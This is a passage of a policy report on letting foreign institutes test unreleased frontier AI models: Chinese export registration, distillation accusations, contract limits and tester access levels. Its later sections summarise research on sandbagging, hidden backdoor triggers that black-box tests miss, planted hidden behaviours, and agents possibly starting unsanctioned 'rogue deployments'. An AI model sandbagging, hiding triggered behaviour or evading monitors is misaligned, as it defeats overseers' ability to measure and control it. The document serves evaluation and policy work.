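Since 16 October 2026, Announcement No. 48 has required companies to register on a commerce ministry website before they export any of the listed technologies. This requirement did not have to wait for the consultation, and it applies until the revised catalogue takes effect. It also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October.

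Companies must register when they transfer ownership of a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under a foreign owner's control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. On the registration form, companies state the exporter, the recipient, the destination, and the technology's purpose and value. Companies judge for themselves whether they need to file.

DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, were the first reported to have registered. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, Yuyuan Tantian wrote that both had done so and had completed open-source releases and licensing for use abroad. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account's assurance that AI companies "can continue with their commercialization efforts as usual". The Chinese text states only that the companies completed the registration formalities,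 and the announcement describes no decision for the ministry to make, although some English reports call this an approval.

The two cases show that registration can be quick for companies the government wants to succeed abroad. We can't infer from them how officials would react to a form that named the British AI Security Institute as the recipient and safety testing as the purpose. But registration is a lighter requirement than the licence that would replace it. Unless an older entry in the catalogue already covers the technology, the rules would make it easier for a Chinese developer to lend a model to a foreign tester now than after the final catalogue takes effect.

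### Testing an unreleased model: a worked example

For example, a British institute might want to test a closed model that a developer in Hangzhou has finished but not yet released. The model has 2.4 trillion parameters, which puts it in the restricted class, and it was trained on no core or important data. The table shows how the draft catalogue would probably treat each part of the test.

| Part of the test | What leaves China | Treatment under the draft |
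|---|---|---|
| Sending prompts through an API | The model's answers | Not a technology export |
| Retraining the model through an API | Answers only, if the new weights stay on the server | Probably not an export |
| Measuring internal activity remotely | Records of the model's computations | Unclear |
| Reading source code or a detailed account of the architecture in Britain | The code or documents | Export, with an ordinary licence |
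| Using a copy on the developer's own cloud outside China | The weights, which the developer still controls | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
| Running a copy on the institute's computers | The weights | Export, with an ordinary licence |
| Working at the developer's office in Hangzhou | Nothing, unless the testers take technology home | Probably not an export |

The access in the first row already allows a good deal of testing. The institute could ask its questions about biology, try jailbreaks and give the model hacking tasks, and the developer could turn off the safeguards on the test account. The ministry was talking about services for customers when it excluded APIs, so a private account on an unreleased model is not exactly the case it had in mind. But the ministry's test is whether weights or code leave China, and they don't in either case.

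Internal measurements are harder to classify. A record of how strongly parts of the network respond to a few hundred prompts contains no weights. A very large set of such records, along with the notes needed to interpret them, might reveal much of the architecture, which is on the controlled list. The ministry has given no rule for when measurements count as technology. The developer could avoid the problem by running the institute's analysis on its own servers and sending back only the conclusions.

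Installing a restricted model in the developer's own cloud abroad may be the most useful option in the table. The ministry said this could qualify for an automatic licence because the risk is easier to control. A developer with a data centre in Singapore, for example, could put the model there and let the institute's staff work on it closely without giving them a copy. The licence would cover moving the model to Singapore, but the ministry might object if it learned that the real purpose was to give a foreign government's testers deep access. The developer would therefore be wise to state that purpose in its application.

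Testing the model in Hangzhou would avoid sending it abroad. American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, whereas the Chinese ministry considers whether the technology crosses the border. Foreign testers still could not take code or design documents out of China, and they would also be subject to Chinese secrecy, espionage and data laws.

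If the institute tested the model's hacking ability and got it to write malware, it would want to include the malware in its report. The ministry says that the controls do not cover products made with the listed technologies, which suggests that exporting a sample of the model's output is not prohibited. But the developer's own system for finding vulnerabilities with AI resembles an entry in the restricted class, so it would be safer for the institute to bring its own tools.

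As long as only the registration duty applies, the developer would have to file a registration before licensing the weights to the institute for use in Britain. The announcement does not list prompts sent through an API, though the ministry could add them by notice.

### Doubts about discretion

Many early objections concerned how far the rules reach and how much discretion they give officials. *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (China Money Network, 2026) reports several. Leonhard Xu of the Berlin consultancy Sinolytics noted that the duty to register applied immediately, even to exports under way, and that its scope would take time to work out, but added that a control is usually not a ban. Ting Peng, a trade lawyer at BZW, warned that registration covers more than ordinary technology transfers and could affect investments and company sales. Even Yuyuan Tantian, which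 defends the draft, reports that the companies consulted on it now care more about whether clearer guidance on applying it will follow.

The ministry replies that the scope is precise and limited, that most entries have technical thresholds, and that the great majority of AI technology will remain free to export. It also says it consulted the main companies beforehand and will remove technologies from the list as they become outdated. Yuyuan Tantian adds that the ministry said more about what it will not control than about what it will.

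This is a reasonable way to decide which models need a licence. A developer can count its model's parameters, and a foreign institute can read the number in the press, whereas the American threshold is classified and known only to a small circle. It is less clear how the ministry will decide on applications. Its answers to reporters give no criteria for granting or refusing an ordinary licence, and "relatively controllable", its phrase for the risk of using a company's own cloud abroad, is very vague. Two developers with the same model and the same British partner might therefore get different results.

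Officials can defend some of this freedom, because a government can't list every harmful deal in advance, and the Manus sale took a form that the existing rules had not prevented. But the same freedom lets them use licences as a bargaining tool. Wendy Cutler of the Asia Society Policy Institute told reporters that the draft showed how fragile the trade truce with Washington was, and that the United States might soon retaliate. If it did, Chinese officials could leave an American evaluator's request unanswered for reasons unrelated to the model.

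The same freedom could also help testers. After President Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed to begin discussions on AI, and the ministry says it wants to work with other countries against the spread of dangerous AI and the loss of control over it. It could act on that by adding pre-release safety tests to the list of exports that get automatic licences, either in the final catalogue or in a later revision. Chinese developers would then know they could agree to a foreign institute's tests, and the ministry would still see every request.

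## The developers' view: outside testers can leak weights, methods and capabilities

Even if both governments allowed a foreign institute to test an unreleased model, the developer would still have to agree. A developer's most valuable property is information, some of which a tester could copy onto a disk or remember. The amount a tester could take depends on the level of access.

### What a developer could lose

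Leaked weights would do the most harm, because whoever has them can run the model without the developer and train away its safeguards. The weights are also easy to carry. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters (PC Watch, 2026), which would fit on a portable hard drive at one byte each. An institute with a copy could lose it to a thief or a dishonest employee even if its managers kept every promise. But evaluators can do even white-box work without a copy, so fear of losing the weights is a poor reason to refuse a test.

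Architecture and training methods are harder to protect once a tester has seen them. Suppose the design documents show that a developer made its model much better at programming by changing the order of its training data. A researcher who read this could pass it on in one sentence, and searching their laptop would not reveal it. Anthropic withheld much of METR's evidence for fear of helping other developers, and METR was an American reviewer it had agreed to let in.

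A tester with only black-box access sees none of this, but it does collect the model's answers, which a rival can use as training data. It also learns that the model exists, how well it performs and roughly when it will be released. A competitor with that information could bring forward its own launch. These facts matter less than the other secrets because they lose their value on release day.

The test results can be sensitive too. Criminals can use a jailbreak that works on the finished model until the developer fixes it, and a written warning could help anyone who later sues. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the developer xAI, has said that liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) argues that company lawyers will give this liability more weight than any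 ethical principle. The developer could avoid the liability by fixing the fault, but if the tester is a foreign government's institute, the developer might have no say over who else reads the warning.

### How distillation works

Distillation trains one model, usually called the student, to answer as another model, the teacher, would. The copier sends the teacher a large number of prompts, say 100,000 programming problems, and stores the answers. It then trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's choices more likely. The copier never sees the teacher's weights, but it does need a reasonably good model to start from and the computing power to train it.

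The teacher's written reasoning is especially valuable because the student can learn the steps as well as the result. This is one reason developers often show customers only a summary. Copiers try to get around this. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek asked Anthropic's model, Claude, to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, which produces scores a developer can use as rewards in training. An evaluator with access to the full reasoning would not need to ask the model to reconstruct it, and log-probabilities would give a copier even more to train on.

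Anthropic accepts distillation as a normal way for developers to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. It objects when competitors distill Claude in violation of its terms. It also warns that these copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so a copy of a model that refuses to help with a biological weapon could provide that help.

### The accusations and the replies

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation by DeepSeek, but gave no count of accounts or queries. Anthropic published figures for three Chinese developers in February 2026. In a letter to two senators that June, it accused Alibaba of running a larger campaign from 22 April to 5 June. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the letter.

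| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Part of about 24,000 |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Part of about 24,000 |
| Alibaba | More than 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |

Anthropic says it identified the first three companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other firms that had seen the same behaviour. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A company that moves this quickly would presumably value access to a model three weeks before its launch.

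The American government made its own accusation on 22 July. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, alleged that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable, one of the two models that the Commerce Department had restricted in June. Moonshot had not responded when Park (2026) reported the allegation in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted 'Covert Industrial Distillation' of Anthropic's Fable*. Alibaba had no comment on Anthropic's letter, according to The Edge Singapore.

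The fullest reply came from China's Ministry of Commerce. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), dated 27 July, a spokesperson said that the accusations had no evidence or legal basis and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models. The spokesperson added that Chinese models come out very soon after American ones, which would leave little time for copying, and that some already lead the world.

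The point about timing has some force for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced on 16 July, 15 days after Anthropic restored access to Fable. But Fable had also been available before the June shutdown, and a developer can train on another model's answers late in development, so a short gap doesn't rule out copying. Anthropic's evidence is also limited, because the company has described but not published the records that led it to each company, and the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model learned from them. Even so, suspicion may be enough for a developer to refuse a Chinese tester.

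### Could an evaluator copy a model?

Evaluators seldom publish how many prompts they send, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose an institute runs a thorough test through an API:

- 500 biology questions, asked 10 times each: 5,000 exchanges
- a search for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 attempts: 30,000
- 2,000 jailbreak conversations of 10 turns each: 20,000
- 50 hacking tasks, tried 10 times each, with 150 steps per attempt: 75,000

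That allows 130,000 exchanges for the whole test. MiniMax's alleged campaign was 100 times as large, and Alibaba's more than 220 times. Alibaba's averaged 640,000 exchanges a day for 45 days. An evaluator matching that rate would use up the test's allowance in about five hours, and any developer watching the account would notice.

DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges, however, are only slightly more than the imagined test would use. The number of queries therefore can't prove that a tester is harmless, and the content of the answers matters at least as much. In 2025 DeepSeek reported making small reasoning models by training existing models on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The same year, a team led from Stanford University needed only 1,000 questions, with worked reasoning from a Google model, to roughly double an open model's score on a hard mathematics competition.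 The open model was already capable, and the examples mostly trained it to use its existing knowledge.

An evaluator could not reproduce a whole frontier model from a few hundred biology questions and some jailbreaks, but it might well copy a narrower ability. The hacking tasks in the example would produce 500 long records of a leading model using software tools with its safeguards off, perhaps including its full reasoning. Tool use was among the abilities that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude, and hacking is the ability that most worries the US government. The developers' fear is therefore much more reasonable for cyber tests that reveal full reasoning than for a test of whether the model flatters its users.

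The risk also has to be compared with what happens after launch, when anyone with enough false accounts can collect millions of answers. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 such accounts at the same time. Refusing an evaluator does not prevent this. Compared with an ordinary customer, an evaluator gets access a few weeks earlier, answers without safeguards and, sometimes, the model's reasoning. A developer could withhold the reasoning from a foreign tester and still allow most of the test.

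### Why a contract protects less across a border

Within one country, a developer can have a tester sign a confidentiality agreement and sue if the tester breaks it. A court can order the tester to stop using the material and punish the tester for disobeying. Trade secret law also protects training methods if the developer has taken reasonable steps to keep them secret.

An American developer that won a judgment against an institute in Shanghai would probably have to ask a Chinese court to enforce it, unless the institute had property in the United States. No treaty requires either country to enforce the other's court judgments. The contract could send disputes to arbitration, which would make enforcement easier because both countries have joined the New York Convention on enforcing arbitral awards, but an award of money would not make a published method secret again.

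Such cases are also slow. The American radio maker Motorola sued the Chinese company Hytera in 2017 over documents that engineers had taken in 2008. A jury found for Motorola in 2020, and an appeals court was still considering the damages in 2024. Hytera sold radios in the United States, so American courts could act against its business there. A state testing institute may have no American business, and it might claim immunity as part of a foreign government.

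A contract cannot stop a government from demanding information from its own institute. China's National Intelligence Law obliges organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, so even an honest Chinese evaluator might have to break its contract without being able to tell the developer. A Chinese developer has a similar problem with CAISI, and the NSA could get information without compelling anyone if its own staff took part in the test.

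Anthropic's response to the alleged copying suggests that it expects little from contracts. Its terms already prohibited what it accused Alibaba of doing, yet it asked Congress to punish China through tighter controls on advanced chips. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, also quotes a former head of American export controls who says that querying a model does not export it. But the developer knows who an evaluator is, unlike the holder of a false account, and an institute caught leaking would have trouble getting access to anyone's models again. That might deter an institute more than a lawsuit would, unless its government had ordered the leak.

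### Bars on Chinese users and competing use

American developers already refuse many Chinese customers, but their rules differ. Anthropic, citing national security, offers no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (2026) compares this policy with those of OpenAI and Google. OpenAI restricts access in mainland China and Hong Kong but serves some Chinese-owned companies in other places where it believes it can enforce its protections. Google permits use in Hong Kong and Singapore under rules that ban distillation. Both companies have reportedly supplied the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, although OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba in June 2026 over suspected distillation.

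These are mostly company policies, and a developer can make exceptions to its own policies. Its terms of service would not prevent it from signing a separate agreement with a specific Chinese institute, but doing so would be politically harder. Anthropic, for instance, would have to explain to the senators who received its letter why it was giving a Chinese body early access to a model with the safeguards off.

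Ordinary customer terms can also hinder testing. They commonly forbid customers to bypass a model's safeguards, as jailbreak tests do, or to use its answers to develop competing products. In 2025 Anthropic cut off an OpenAI team's access for breaking its rule on competing use, according to Zeff (2025), in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. A testing agreement would have to waive both rules for the tests. This would be much harder to arrange for Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, than for an institute that only tests.

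### Rivals that tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic have shown that competitors can give each other access to their models for safety testing. In the summer of 2025, each tested the other's models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the public API, after the two companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models. The Claude models were good at keeping hidden instructions secret, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. When tested on whether they made up facts, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions. Anthropic found that OpenAI's models cooperated too readily with some kinds of misuse.

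These were weaknesses that a company might want to hide from its closest rival, but neither company appears to have been harmed by revealing them. The team that Anthropic cut off was a different one, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the dispute was unrelated to the tests. But every model in the exercise was already public, so neither side learned about a coming release or got a head start on copying it.

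The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies discussed a wider, legally binding agreement in 2026. According to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each would have received API access to the other's commercial models for a series of tests and promised not to keep the other's data. Even this plan excluded unreleased models. The talks reached the contract stage before the companies dropped them for unknown reasons. Ehsan suspects that trade secrets, distillation and liability made the deal unattractive. He concludes that such testing will almost certainly have to be compulsory, because the developer bears the commercial cost immediately while the safety benefit is spread widely. No authority could impose such testing on both American and Chinese developers.

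Musk has proposed having rivals review models before release, Fortune reported. The American companies may be moving closer to something like this. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They are also cooperating against Chinese developers by sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Their willingness to trust one another is therefore little evidence of whether they would trust a Chinese tester.

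### What Chinese developers have at stake

As of early December 2026, no leading Chinese developer appears to have published a position on letting foreign institutes test its unreleased models. Many would have less to lose than their American competitors because they publish their weights. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights before the end of the month. A foreign tester who received them a week early would have had little time to exploit them, and a leak would mainly have spoiled the launch. A Chinese developer with a closed model would risk as much as OpenAI or Anthropic does.

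Developers that publish a model's weights usually still keep its training data and methods private, and after July 2026 Chinese developers have a particular reason to keep them from American government testers. When Washington accused Moonshot, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened Chinese firms whose distillation amounted to theft with sanctions and placement on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. CAISI is part of the same department, so if its staff found answers from Claude in a model's training records during a safety test, the findings could be used as evidence against the developer.

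In 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the results of an earlier American evaluation of DeepSeek as proof that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. A Chinese company could reasonably expect him to use a report on its next model in the same way, before the model launched. A British or Singaporean institute, which has no say over American sanctions, would be easier to accept if it could promise not to share the results with the American government.

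## The independent testers' view: a useful test needs deep access, and its risks can be managed

Many independent testers think developers worry too much about leaks and too little about bad tests. A tester who has a few days and an ordinary account may find nothing wrong with a dangerous model, and the developer may then release it with more confidence than it had before the test. These testers see leaks as a familiar problem that banks and drug makers already manage when they let inspectors in.

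Experiments support some kinds of deeper access much better than others. The proposed safeguards mostly depend on the developer having some reason to trust the tester, and it has no such reason when the tester is a rival country's institute.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues, writing in January 2026, make the most detailed case for wider access. A developer can limit a tester's use of the model, the information that comes with it, and the time allowed. Charnock and colleagues combine these limits into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, each of which includes the one before.

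| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time | What a tester can find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts, full reasoning, versions without safety training, filters switched off | Topics in the training data, standing instructions to the model, how well the filters work | At least 20 business days | Obvious weaknesses |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | How the developer ran its own tests, how the model connects to tools | At least 20 business days | A better estimate of the most the model can do, and gaps in its safeguards |
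| AL3 | Reading and changing internal activity, direct access to the filters | Detailed make-up of the training data, full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Hidden abilities and behaviour that prompts may not bring out |

Even AL1 requires more than many testers get. Testers with three weeks or less, as SecureBio had for GPT-6.2 Astra, can run their existing tests, but they usually can't build new ones for the model or repeat those that failed.

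Information about a model helps testers interpret its score. For example, a tester who reads the model's standing instructions may find that it avoids questions about viruses because the developer told it to. Testers can also use such information to check a frightening result before reporting it, which prevents false alarms.

Developers can make up for some limits on testers' access by giving them more access of another kind. A developer that can give testers only a week could provide log-probabilities, so that they need fewer samples. A developer worried about revealing its methods could allow deeper access to the model but withhold the design documents. This second arrangement should suit testing by foreigners, who could remember a training method and take it home. But documents cannot make up for shallow access to the model when the fault is a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that only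 a hidden trigger sets off.

Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach". Developers had already granted parts of it to various outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had shown British and American government testers several versions of their filters, along with design details and known weaknesses. AL3 was more speculative. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for AL3 came from open models.

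### What prompts alone miss

The clearest numbers concern dangerous knowledge that a developer has tried to remove. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight published methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from a small open model. They then tried to recover it, both with prompts and by altering the model itself.

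The original model answered 70% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. The best method for removing the knowledge cut this to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The strongest prompt attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester with black-box access would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The strongest attack on the model itself raised it to 66%. For seven of the eight removal methods, the gap between the two kinds of attack was 23 to 40 percentage points. The eighth resisted attack better but left the model barely fluent.

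This matters most for a model whose weights the developer plans to publish, as many Chinese developers do, because anyone can then fine-tune it. Fine-tuning is also useful for testing a closed model, even if customers can't fine-tune it, because Che and colleagues found that it gave a cautious estimate of how well prompt attacks the tester hadn't thought of might work.

Fine-tuning also helps when a model hides its abilities during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team train five models, two of which deliberately did badly on certain tests, and a second team try to find those two. Using prompts and some readings of internal activity, the second team judged only one of the five models correctly and wrongly flagged all three honest ones as sandbagging. Once it could also train the models, it judged two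 correctly, which is still below the average of 2.5 expected from random guessing.

Training was far better at recovering the hidden ability. One correct example of the test task was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models. A tester could therefore measure how dangerous a model is without proving that it had hidden anything. Taylor and colleagues warn that sandbagging may be harder to undo in models that do it for reasons of their own.

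Rare triggers are even harder to detect. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a trigger, and a share ε of the test prompts contain it. The chance that *m* random prompts all miss it is (1 − ε)^*m*. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves that, for such models, the average error of any risk estimate based on random prompts can't fall below a fixed multiple of that chance. If the trigger occurs in one test prompt in a million, an evaluator that sends 130,000 prompts, the size of the imagined test in the previous section, has an 88% chance of never seeing it. Real users may set it off much more often, because they write different prompts.

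In theory, a detector that reads the model's internal state solves this, because the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is in the test. But the number does depend heavily on the detector's accuracy. By the paper's formula, estimating the risk to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 15,400 samples if the detector is right 90% of the time, and about 247,000 if it is right 60% of the time. Good detectors are also not easy to build. Those in the sandbagging game raised false alarms when the opposing team gave honest models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives.

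Other experiments weaken the case for white-box access. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a quiet preference for Russia's interests, in 56 models. They had an AI agent look for the behaviours with various tools. With ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which was black-box, raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second AI model to write many varied openings, which the tested model continues as plain text, outside the usual chat format.

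Tools that read or changed the models' internals helped with some models, but none matched the best black-box tools, and one cut success to 22.3%. For the models best trained to keep their secret, no tool of either kind raised success more than 2.1 percentage points above ordinary chat. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, also found that black-box methods worked best. The most effective was to write the beginning of the model's answer and let the model finish it.

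Human experts might make better use of internal readings than the agent did, and the tests used only fairly small open models with faults that researchers had planted. Still, the results suggest that a foreign tester should first ask for fine-tuning access, which has the strongest evidence behind it. Plain-text continuation and prewritten answers come next. An ordinary account may not allow them, but a developer can enable them without revealing any weights. White-box access carries more risk, and its practical advantage is less certain.

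### Looking at the company as well

A tester may also need to know how the developer itself uses the model. Apollo Research argues that some of the worst risks arise inside the company, long before release, and depend partly on whether the company monitors every copy of the model in use.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows what testers can learn with wider access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and gave it private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR could not have reached that conclusion by testing one finished model through an API.

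Deep access can also lead a tester to disagree with the developer. METR drew on extensive private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

This kind of access is the least realistic for a foreign institute, because the company would have to tell a rival country's testers how it does its research, which it would hide even from a competitor at home.

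### Matching access to risk

Testers have also tried to describe the dangers of access more precisely. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper for the think tank RUSI, drew on three online workshops held from October to December 2025 with evaluators, security specialists, policy experts and people from the AI companies. In all, 39 experts contributed. Google, one of the companies that would have to grant access, helped pay for the project.

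Their Access–Risk Matrix is a grid of eight kinds of access and eight risks. The rating is high if an attack would be much harder without that kind of access, medium if the access clearly helps, and low if it contributes only indirectly. The row for reading a model's internals looks like this:

| Risk | Rating | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | High | Someone copies the weights |
| Rebuilding its abilities | Medium | Someone learns how its designers built it |
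| Tampering with the model | Not rated | |
| Getting round the safeguards | Medium | The internals show where they are weak |
| Use in real attacks | Medium | An attacker uses what the internals reveal |
| Accidental exposure | High | Someone leaves the weights in badly configured cloud storage |
| Stolen passwords | Medium | A thief gets into the research environment |
| Access that outlasts the test | Not rated | |

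The accidental kind of leak has happened before. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers its LLaMA model, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network.

This row combines reading the weights with reading the activity they produce, which makes remote white-box testing look more dangerous than it is. A tester who sees only the activity, through an API, doesn't hold the weights and so can't lose them. The paper calls its ratings indicative, and a developer could reasonably split the row in two. It rates permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access overall, and sending prompts and seeing evaluation results as the least risky.

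The independent testers list measures against every risk except tampering, and say whether the developer alone or both sides should carry them out. To guard against theft, the developer could keep the weights in secure hardware and have testers work on machines that can't export data. Both sides could also log sessions, screen staff and agree to destroy data afterwards. Accounts should expire automatically so that access doesn't outlast the test.

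The paper covers only the testing of closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It excludes government regulators, and its controls are designed for cases where the developer has granted access for a legitimate evaluation.

### Protections that testers already use

The most common protection is to keep the model on the developer's servers. The developer logs each query, limits how many a tester can send, and closes the account when the test ends. Nearly every test through an API uses some of these measures. These measures can also spoil the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that evaluators have struggled with very low query limits, updates that made earlier results useless, and providers that switched to a weaker version without notice when their servers were busy.

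Testing on the developer's premises is newer, but it is already happening. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given six METR researchers company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its risk team. Other industries also use escorts and rooms where visitors can read documents but not remove them, and Charnock and colleagues recommend both for AI.

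Secure hardware could let the two sides work together without showing each other their secrets. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer chip, and a test inside one would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test.
2. The chip loads the program, encrypts the memory it uses, and issues a signed fingerprint of it.
3. Each side checks that the fingerprint matches the agreed program.
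4. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases only what both sides agreed to, such as a score.

The tester never sees the weights. The developer also never sees the test questions, which matters to a government whose questions about biology or hacking are sensitive.

A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of a special chip. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights and runs the test. It then produces a proof that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers, and the tester can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof for a large model takes an enormous amount of computing.

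Charnock and colleagues thought in January 2026 that both tools needed to become more efficient and easier to use. Enclaves, for instance, still required everyone involved to be online at the same time. No published evaluation of an unreleased frontier model appears to have relied on either tool.

### Permission or legal power

Testers need the developer's permission for almost all of this access, and that affects what they report. In METR's February pilot, any company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its private information, without METR disclosing the withdrawal. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how it designed the pilot and how hard it fought redactions. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor very relevant.

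The terms have improved. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, though it can demand redactions in pre-agreed categories, including model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it lets outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such arrangements may achieve little if the findings don't influence the company's decisions.

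The European Union can require access by law. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the provider of a general-purpose model. Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model, either to check compliance when those documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The office can appoint independent experts for the evaluation, and the Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

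Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the AI Office had used Article 92 by early December, because the office could evaluate a model without announcing it.

Article 92 may also not cover tests before release. The Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, so the office probably can't demand access to one still in development. The code of practice fills part of this gap, because companies that sign it commit to outside evaluation before launch, with "appropriate" access. Signing is voluntary, and no leading Chinese developer had signed by August 2025.

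The code interprets "appropriate" partly by accepted practice among developers. This gives developers an incentive to limit access, because a company that grants deep access may raise the standard for itself and its competitors. If they all keep to short black-box tests, the AI Office will find it harder to argue that the code requires more.

A regulator's legal powers also can't remove another country's restrictions. If the Commission demanded source code from a Chinese developer with a model on the European market, the developer might need an export licence from Beijing under the October draft. It could then face a European fine for refusing or Chinese penalties for complying.

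### When the tester answers to a hostile state

Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored attackers among the main threats for seven of their eight risks. But they mostly mean spies who steal or abuse an evaluator's access. If a Chinese state institute tested an American model, or CAISI tested a Chinese one, the developer would be giving that access to the government it fears.

Staff vetting would be the first protection to fail. An American company can't properly investigate researchers at a state laboratory in Shanghai without help from the government it is worried about. Promises to destroy data are little better, because the developer couldn't check whether the institute had kept a copy.

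Controls on the developer's own servers are much more reliable because they don't depend on the tester's intentions. An institute can't copy weights it never receives, and a query limit applies to every tester. But a log may reveal misuse only after the tester has the answers, and a few thousand answers may be enough to distill a narrow skill into another model. Deeper access can leak more. Charnock and colleagues note that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. A developer might therefore withhold them from a rival's institute but still allow fine-tuning on its own servers.

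Enclaves need physical security. In 2025 several academic teams extracted secrets from enclaves on Intel and AMD server chips by attaching cheap equipment to the computer's memory. A developer therefore shouldn't put its weights on a machine in a hostile state's laboratory, even inside an enclave. If the machine stays with the developer, the tester has to worry that the developer could extract its secret questions in the same way.

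No protection can stop testers from learning what the test was meant to find out, such as which kinds of network the model can break into. To protect itself, the developer could show testers only a score, but that would make the test shallower, because testers often discover problems by reading the model's answers and following up on anything odd.

The tester also has reason to be suspicious. The sandbagging game resembled a dishonest developer training its model to fool evaluators, and the evaluators lost even when they could fine-tune the models. An American institute with a remote account in China would also have to trust that the account ran the same model the developer later released. A signed fingerprint of the weights could confirm the match if the developer provided one and the institute could check it against the released version.

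## The view that testing after release is enough

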